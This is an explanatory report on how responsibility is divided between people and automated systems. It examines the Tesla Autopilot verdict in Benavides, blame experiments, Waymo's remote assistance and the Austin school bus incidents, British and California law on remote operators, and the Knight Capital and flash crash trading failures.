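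Tesla said that more than 70 models had driver assistance that year. Only one, a Cadillac, used geofencing, which is software that restricts a function to approved roads. Unlike Tesla's cars, the Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. Emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and extending it to roadside objects would have made cars brake for hazards that did not exist. Tesla explained that a "shadow mode" had found the objects that the car did detect. This program gathered data for future functions and was not connected to the brakes or steering.

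This was Tesla's strongest argument. Uber had also feared false alarms. Tesla's expert had also driven three other 2019 cars towards a parked vehicle at night, and Tesla argued that these tests showed no car of that year could have avoided the crash. Bloom admitted the night tests as evidence but excluded the daytime ones, which used a target in the car's own lane at 25 mph. However, the expert had switched off the test cars' driver-assistance functions, so the tests matched the crash only if pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot, which was disputed.

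Tesla's last argument was that Autopilot did not cause the crash. It noted that people drop phones in cars without Autopilot, that other drivers have run the same stop sign without it, and that no geofence would have stopped McGee from accelerating. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone in an ordinary car.

### The plaintiffs' case: Tesla encouraged the inattention

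The plaintiffs argued that McGee's carelessness was a foreseeable result of how Tesla had designed and sold Autopilot. Because a manufacturer must guard against foreseeable carelessness, they did not need to show that McGee was blameless.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions for which engineers designed it. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and with full attention, but its software let them switch it on along Card Sound Road. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers build in limits to prevent use outside the design domain, and General Motors had done so. Tesla replied that at Level 2 the driver decides where to use the system.

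Tesla defended the driver's freedom to choose when and where to use Autopilot, and the injured parties wanted software to restrict it. This reversed the usual positions on human control. Tesla had a legal interest in the driver's authority, since a driver who makes that choice is easier to hold responsible for the result.

The second alleged defect was the car's driver monitoring, which checked for hands on the wheel. According to Tesla, the sensor detected McGee's hands throughout the last 20 seconds, when he was looking for his phone and not at the road. Tesla offered this as proof that he was in control, but it is also evidence that the sensor did not measure attention.

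In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for ignoring warnings, each of which locked him out of Autosteer for the rest of a drive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. On the final trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, proposed that three forced shutdowns should disable Autosteer for a week and that the car should explain each shutdown to the driver.

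The strikeouts are better evidence against Tesla than the missing geofence because they concern McGee rather than drivers in general, and because Tesla's cars had recorded them before the crash, much as Uber's cameras had recorded operators with phones. A week's suspension would probably have left McGee without Autosteer that night. He could still have dropped his phone, but having to keep the car in its lane would have given him a reason to look up quickly.

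The plaintiffs also blamed the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's publicity. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. But he called Autopilot a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes, while accepting that it did not make the car self-driving. These beliefs are compatible, just as a captain can be responsible for a flight and still expect the copilot to speak up.

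The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined whether Autopilot weakened drivers' supervision. It found that the system gave drivers more confidence than its weak checks on their attention justified. Tesla objected that NHTSA published this finding five years after the crash, so it was not evidence of what the company should have known in 2019.

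In June 2025 Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each is a substantial factor, and that the plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty that a safer design would have kept McGee off his phone. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages (Fortune, 2025).

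### The verdict and the appeal

In its verdict on 1 August 2025, the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's 33 per cent share came to $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay the remaining share, about $86 million, under this judgment. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

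Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier case, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. But the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders who had not chosen to use Autopilot. The school's later commentary, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), called the *Benavides* verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory, but warned that an appeal might reduce or overturn it.

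Before trial, the two sides agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but they disagreed about which figure to multiply. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reported that Tesla multiplied only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs multiplied the full $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

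Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that the jury had heard inflammatory evidence about Musk, other accidents and the company's handling of the car's data. Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

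Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July 2026, business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They warned that manufacturers would abandon safety technology if including one innovative function exposed them to liability for not including others. In September, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending that month.

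### What "33 per cent" measures

A percentage of fault is the jury's judgement of one party's blame for an injury relative to the other parties', and it is used to divide the compensatory damages. Tesla's share of the $129 million was $42.6 million, and at 10 per cent it would have been $12.9 million. The jury set the punitive award separately because that award punishes conduct.

The figure does not measure physical causation. Suppose that McGee would have stopped if he had looked up, and that he would have looked up if Tesla had suspended his Autosteer after the third strikeout. Either change alone would have prevented the crash, so each failure was fully necessary for it. A jury cannot assign 100 per cent to both failures, because its percentages must add up to 100.

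The verdict's 67–33 split also doesn't measure control. McGee alone controlled the car's speed while Autosteer kept it in its lane, and nobody could calculate those percentages from these facts. Most of Tesla's alleged failures lay in decisions its staff made long before the trip. The verdict takes account of those decisions, which a record of who was operating each function at the moment of impact would omit.

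The 33 per cent figure also does not show the jury's reasons. The plaintiffs had offered four theories: the missing road limits, the weak driver monitoring, the braking and warning systems, and inadequate warnings to customers. Tesla complained that nobody could tell which of them the jury had accepted, and asked for a new trial if even one lacked evidence. The figure therefore gives engineers little guidance on what to fix. It also does not show whether Autopilot makes driving safer overall, since a system could prevent many crashes and still contribute to this one.

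Tesla thought any fair division would put McGee's share of the responsibility much closer to 100 per cent. No measurement could prove Tesla wrong. Judges can overturn a division that goes against the clear weight of the evidence, but within that limit two careful juries could reach different numbers.

### How people blame a driver and a car that both err

Psychologists can vary one fact at a time, which is not possible in a trial. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The research appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020.

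Each shared car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. The first experiment compared four cars, with either a human or a machine in each role. The second compared the two human-machine cars with an ordinary car and a fully autonomous one.

The scenarios also varied in who made the mistake. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Only the second driver had erred, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had erred.

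When a human and a machine shared a car and both made errors, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human, whichever was the main driver. In the control cases, where both drivers were human or both were machines, participants blamed the two about equally. If people simply blamed the main driver more, or the monitor more, those cases would have shown the same gap.

Awad and colleagues warned that if jurors think the same way, lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty automation, and national safety rules may have to apply that pressure instead.

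The Miami verdict is weak evidence for the same pattern. The jury assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of the responsibility, but it was comparing him with a company rather than a car, and it had heard about strikeouts, marketing and speeding. The roles were also less clear than in the experiment. Tesla presented McGee as the main driver, while the plaintiffs presented him as relying on the car to drive. The $200 million in punitive damages also more than offset any leniency the jurors showed the machine.

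In later experiments, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human driver of the same partly automated car had. This conflicts with the finding that people blame whichever driver erred, human or automated, to a similar degree. The result doesn't show how people assign blame when both err, as in Key Largo.

### Measuring a person's share with information theory

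In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility without asking anyone for a judgement. They treat the human and the machine as equal parts of one system through which information flows. Both can take part in acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The model calculates how much of the variation in the outcome comes from the person alone.

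Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. For an outcome with several possible values, each with probability p,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An even chance between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The person's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty that remains once the machine's contribution is known:

responsibility = H(outcome | machine's contribution) ÷ H(outcome)

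A value of 0 means the machine's contribution completely determines the outcome, and a value of 1 means knowing that contribution does not help predict the outcome.

Suppose a machine recommends braking half the time, and the driver follows the recommendation 90 per cent of the time, whether it is to brake or not. Overall, the car brakes in half of the cases, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 90 per cent chance of one outcome and a 10 per cent chance of the other:

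−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The driver's responsibility is therefore about 47 per cent. If the driver follows the machine 99 per cent of the time, that share falls to about 8 per cent. The driver has the same pedals, the same legal authority and the final decision in both cases, but that decision differs from the machine's less often in the second.

As departures from the system's recommendations become rarer, the driver's share of the uncertainty falls more slowly than one might expect at first, then more steeply. A driver who departs from one recommendation in ten still accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty, because rare departures are hard to predict. A person who must approve each decision but almost always does so accounts for very little of it.

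Douer and Meyer later tested the measure in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with automated aids of differing quality. The calculated values correlated strongly with the responsibility participants actually took and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took more responsibility than the model predicted.

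The measure scores how unpredictable a driver is given the machine's recommendation, not how good the driver's judgement is. A driver who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100 per cent. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the driver's action can still be predicted from the recommendation. The whole job of a driver who holds a switch is to be ready to intervene, yet a vigilant driver who agrees with an excellent machine also scores close to 0, even if that driver would have caught its first serious error.

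It also describes a pattern over many decisions, while a court has to judge a single decision. Even a complete record of McGee's trips would give only an average for each function. He would score 100 per cent for stopping at the sign, since the car contributed nothing to it, and far less for staying in the lane.

The calculation's largest omission is Tesla's responsibility. It can divide responsibility between McGee and the car, but it assigns none to the people who designed the car. Tesla's decision to allow Autosteer on Card Sound Road was the same on every trip, and a choice that never varies has an entropy of 0, so the calculation treats it as part of the background.

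## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in cars without drivers, so after a crash a jury could not divide responsibility between the company and a driver, as the jury in Miami did. But the cars can send questions to staff hundreds or thousands of miles away and use the answers in deciding what to do, which the industry calls remote assistance.

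In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. In its reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless-truck company Aurora drew the distinction the industry relies on between remote assistants and remote drivers. A remote assistant supplies information or advice, and the driving software alone decides whether and how to act on it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance.

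### Questions, answers and delays

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the procedure in the company's letter to Markey. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which Waymo assigns to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent answers and is then available for other requests. Some requests are about the cabin, such as whether it is clean, and others are for a path around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and McNamara wrote that it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. The car can also reject an agent's answer. In a video Waymo published in 2024, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

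Agents do not help the cars avoid collisions. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car braked by itself. An agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Roughly half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way transmission delay was 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. The car waits longer because the agent also has to look at the scene and respond. McNamara put the average total at "a matter of seconds" but gave no exact figure.

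These numbers give an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. In a week, seventy agents working round the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention, and the fleet drives about 4 million miles. Even if no agent ever paused, that is less than 11 seconds per mile, and a car at 30 mph takes two minutes to drive a mile. Staff therefore cannot be driving the cars remotely or giving each one their full attention. This limit does not show how often a car needs an answer, because a useful answer may take only a few seconds.

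A Waymo agent helps with the interpreting stage of the decision cycle, and the software decides and acts. The agent is not a gate in the usual sense, because the car can go ahead without an answer. The agent is not much of a switch either, because someone who is not watching cannot stop a mistake if the software never requested help with it. The software also determines when a person looks at what it is doing, which reverses the usual arrangement in oversight.

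Companies give their staff different powers.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Whether they can move the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A specialist team can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path or destination, and nudge it a short way forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
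| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess a scene and suggest paths | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve unusual ones that the vehicle proposes | No |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |

Waymo's 2 mph tool is for moving a stopped car out of a travel lane, and it allows only a short movement at fixed steering angles. Waymo had never used it outside training when McNamara wrote.

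Tesla's remote staff come closest to being drivers. According to Tesla's letter, they may take direct control after every other measure has failed, so that the company can move a badly placed car without sending someone to it. They can do this only if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph and its software grants them access. It is unclear what they could do if that software were at fault.

May Mobility's remote agents must approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The software must also validate the agents' suggestions, so the person and the software both have to agree.

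The companies say their vehicles are safe even if no one answers. If nobody responds to an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and a Waymo car that loses its connection looks for a place to pull over. Stopping is usually a harmless default for a single car, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions with dead traffic lights while they waited for human confirmation (SFist, *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1*, 2026). A small pool of staff can serve a large fleet if requests come at different times, but a blackout can produce many at once. Waymo has since updated its software to handle blackouts better.

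### The school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars had broken this rule before any known mistake by a remote agent. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the violations to an August 2025 software release. The cars slowed or stopped for buses, then classified themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. By 17 November it had updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles.

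The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

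The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The human agent erred by giving a wrong answer, but the car did the driving. McNamara told Markey that the software is responsible for all real-time driving and decisions and that agents only advise, so Waymo cannot consistently treat the agent's "No" as a command. The car would presumably have waited if the agent had answered "Yes", and it would have waited despite the "No" if the software had kept it stopped until the stop arms folded. Either change would have prevented the violation, just as either McGee or Tesla could probably have prevented the crash at Key Largo.

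The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that either condition was missing. An agent can answer a yes-or-no question from a general impression, but would have to look at the stop arms to describe what they are doing. The NTSB has not reported what the agent saw or why they answered as they did.

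The locus of control also depends on what the car would have done if nobody had replied, which the NTSB has not reported. If the car would have stayed where it was, it in effect needed the agent's approval to go, although Waymo calls the agent's role advice. If the software would soon have decided to go anyway, as it had the previous autumn, the agent's answer only made the car go sooner, and the decision was still the software's.

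### What it would take to reject a wrong answer

The car in Waymo's video could hold back from the suggested path because its own sensors had detected the cyclist. In Austin, the software requested advice on the point it was uncertain about. A car that rejects advice only when it contradicts what the software has established will miss errors on points where the software is uncertain.

The car did have some evidence, since it had already stopped for the bus. Its software could treat an agent's answer as more evidence and not as a verdict. Suppose it puts the probability of active signals at 90 per cent, and agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. These values are invented. After a "No", the probability becomes:

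P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The probability that the signals were active would still be about one in three. If passing a loading bus is 20 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when that probability is below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, so it should keep waiting or ask someone else. A second "No" would lower the probability to about 2 per cent if the two agents' errors were independent, but two people looking at the same poor image could easily make the same mistake.

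A stationary car has time to ask remote staff twice. But designers cannot just make it quicker to overrule them, because it may then block a road when staff correctly tell it to move. Game-theoretic models of deference to a fallible person formalise this trade-off.

A car can also rely on correct human instructions for too long, so it has to keep checking whether they still apply as the road changes. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which one of its cars had followed directions from an officer who was then temporarily obstructed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

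### What the companies would not tell Markey

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that none of the seven companies would disclose how often staff intervene. The office argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests was "not material" because the software settles most of them before anyone answers. That is a good objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would leave out requests that had no effect on the plan. May Mobility objected that comparisons could mislead because companies measure these things differently, a problem that a common definition would solve.

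Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only company using remote staff overseas. About half of its remote agents work in the Philippines, and they must hold a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules, retrains all agents every six months and reserves the most complex emergencies for its American team.

The office was also concerned about delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional, where data travelled more slowly from the vehicle to the agent than back. The office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that neither research nor a federal standard had set a limit for remote assistance. Waymo and Zoox answered that delay matters less when the car does its own driving. The Austin incident supports them on this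 narrow point, because the car was standing still and getting the same wrong answer sooner would not have helped.

Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cited Austin as a reason for doubt. The office asked whether the agent held a US licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the answer. The NTSB had already reported that the agent was in Michigan. Waymo's agents without US licences are in the Philippines, so this agent very probably had one, and a licence requirement would not have prevented the mistake. The connection was also probably one of Waymo's faster ones. Why the car accepted the answer remains unexplained. One incident cannot show whether overseas staff make more errors about American road rules, and Waymo has not published error rates for its centres.

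On 31 March Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A count of unplanned stops could reveal cars that get stuck while waiting for help, but it would not include a case like Austin, where the car received an answer and drove on. Another of Markey's bills, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would keep self-driving technology within its operational design domain.

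The NTSB's account of the Austin incident was still preliminary in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board was also investigating a Waymo car that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A software update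 that changes what the car does by itself cannot prevent a wrong answer from an agent unless it also changes how the car asks for answers or uses them.

### Who takes the driver's place in British law

Traffic law developed around human drivers, so legislators have had to decide who takes the driver's place. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of the driving software as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead divides the driver's duties among several roles.

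A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that relies on an attentive driver, such as one using Autopilot or the test car in Tempe, would fail. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the vehicle keeps passing.

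The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control but is not controlling it. Prosecutors generally cannot charge this person over the way the car drives itself. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car issues a transition demand, a request to resume driving within a set time. The immunity ends if the person does not respond in time. The Act is therefore clear about a driver like McGee, provided that the regulator has authorised the car as self-driving.

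A robotaxi may carry passengers without having a user-in-charge. A licensed no-user-in-charge operator must then oversee the journey by detecting problems and responding to them. Remote staff would normally work for this operator.

Suppose a British robotaxi broke a traffic rule because a remote agent had given it a wrong answer. The regulator could investigate the self-driving entity because its software accepted the answer, and the operator because its staff gave it. A company that held both roles would be accountable either way, but two separate companies could each blame the other. The Act lets the regulator issue fines and compliance notices to both, but it contains no formula for dividing the fault between them.

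The Act also leaves many of the operator's duties to later regulations. It will probably be difficult to separate assisting a car from monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Waymo's agents, who wait for questions, are probably assisting. If a company had staff watch each car closely and stand ready to stop it, that might suggest the car was not self-driving, even though the extra attention could make it safer.

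Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer first compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would also make it harder for companies to withhold figures such as those Markey requested, because an authorised company can commit a crime by giving the regulator false or incomplete safety information. The information would go to the regulator and would not necessarily become public. In 2025 the British government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

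### Citing a company in California

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. Even with this definition, a police officer in San Bruno who saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in 2025 could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to receive it. The officer notified the company instead.

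Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech explains. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. The 2024 law that created these notices did not provide for traditional tickets and fines, SFist reported.

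The DMV's power to restrict a company matters more than a fine would. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a series of incidents in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, operate for shorter hours, avoid certain roads or put a person back in the vehicle. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars had entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. That restriction affects the people who design and manage the system, unlike a ticket for an individual driver.

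California also distinguishes between remote assistants and remote drivers. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it aligned both definitions with the SAE's after companies complained that its draft did not match industry standards. Under these definitions, a Tesla employee moving a car at 8 mph would be a remote driver, while the agent in Michigan whose one-word answer preceded the illegal manoeuvre would be an assistant. The distinction depends on who operates the vehicle's controls, so someone can count as only an adviser even if the car would not have moved without their answer.

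The 2024 law requires that a remote human operator be able to immobilise a car, but staff can use this power only if they know that something is wrong. The rules partly address this by requiring companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. They also require cars to leave an area within two minutes of an emergency order.

California does not require companies to reveal how often their cars request advice. Companies must report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. They do not have to report a stop if the car receives an answer and continues.

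State senator Dave Cortese has proposed limiting how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets under new DMV rules*. This would be hard to apply to Waymo, whose agents do not continuously monitor any vehicles. A limit on the number of cars per agent on duty would cover Waymo's agents and address the queues that can form in a blackout. It would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where an agent was available and replied.

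## Knight Capital's automated trading failure, 2012

An automated trading agent is a program that reads market prices, decides what orders to place and sends them to an exchange. People set its strategy and limits beforehand, such as the largest position it may hold, but do not direct individual trades. Some programs choose which shares to buy, while others carry out a purchase someone has already chosen and decide when, where and in what portions to place the orders.

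The people who monitor such a program can usually stop it, but it keeps trading unless they do. It can therefore continue to act while they work out what is wrong, unlike the Waymo car in Austin, which stood still while it waited for an answer.

Knight Capital, a broker based in New Jersey, accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the fullest account. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

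### Old code on the eighth server

The failure began in Knight's order router, which received large "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had traded the full amount. An older function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

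In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code to support the programme and replace Power Peg. The code reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

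The flag now started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 companies. In 74 others it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

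### What Knight's staff did

Knight had a chance to find the mistake before it cost anything. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Separate pre-market orders had triggered the emails. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the intervention time was almost an hour and a half, far longer than in any of the car crashes. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

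Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit, so the person watching had to know it already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

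Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the New York Stock Exchange also noticed the problem and contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Traders at other firms told them that brokers normally have a command to halt trading at once. It is unclear whether Knight had one. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a system from the market. The staff therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

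The staff had some reason to hesitate, because the router normally handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate orders. One of their attempted repairs made matters worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers on which it was working. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to a fault that appears the same day, but new orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

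Knight's staff went through the whole decision cycle. They saw the positions, suspected the new code, decided to remove it and did so. But they had misunderstood the fault, so more time or a more powerful override might not have helped unless they had stopped the router.

### What each minute cost

The SEC's totals give a rough idea of how much damage the software did while people were deliberating.

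| | Total | Average per minute | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions, bought and sold short | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up. At the average rate, the router would have passed that limit in less than a second. A person watching a screen could not have enforced it, but software could have by rejecting further orders. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but had not connected this account's limit to the router.

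Trading increased after the first minute, which the averages do not show. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that total volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12 per cent above the previous week's average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it in the third. The excess peaked at 9:58 and then fell sharply. The first minutes therefore probably cost less than the later ones. The attempted repair may explain part of the rise, but the SEC did not report when it took place.

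In the car crashes, there was a moment after which intervention was useless. Knight's staff could have reduced the loss at any point, but each minute of diagnosis added to it. Suppose they had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the positions were an error, and had expected to need ten minutes to find out. At the average rate, the expected cost of leaving the router running would have been:

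0.1 × 10 minutes × $10.2 million per minute ≈ $10 million

The staff should then have disconnected the system before investigating, unless the interruption would have cost more than $10 million. They could not have known the $10.2 million figure that morning, because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions. But a firm can calculate in advance what size of unexplained position justifies disconnecting a system, so that nobody has to work it out during a crisis.

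### The five-second pause in Chicago

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, two years before Knight's failure, an exchange's software stopped trading without waiting for a person to decide. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the US futures regulator. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if the price was falling.

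By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. It was designed to pause trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but could not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does at the beginning of the day. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

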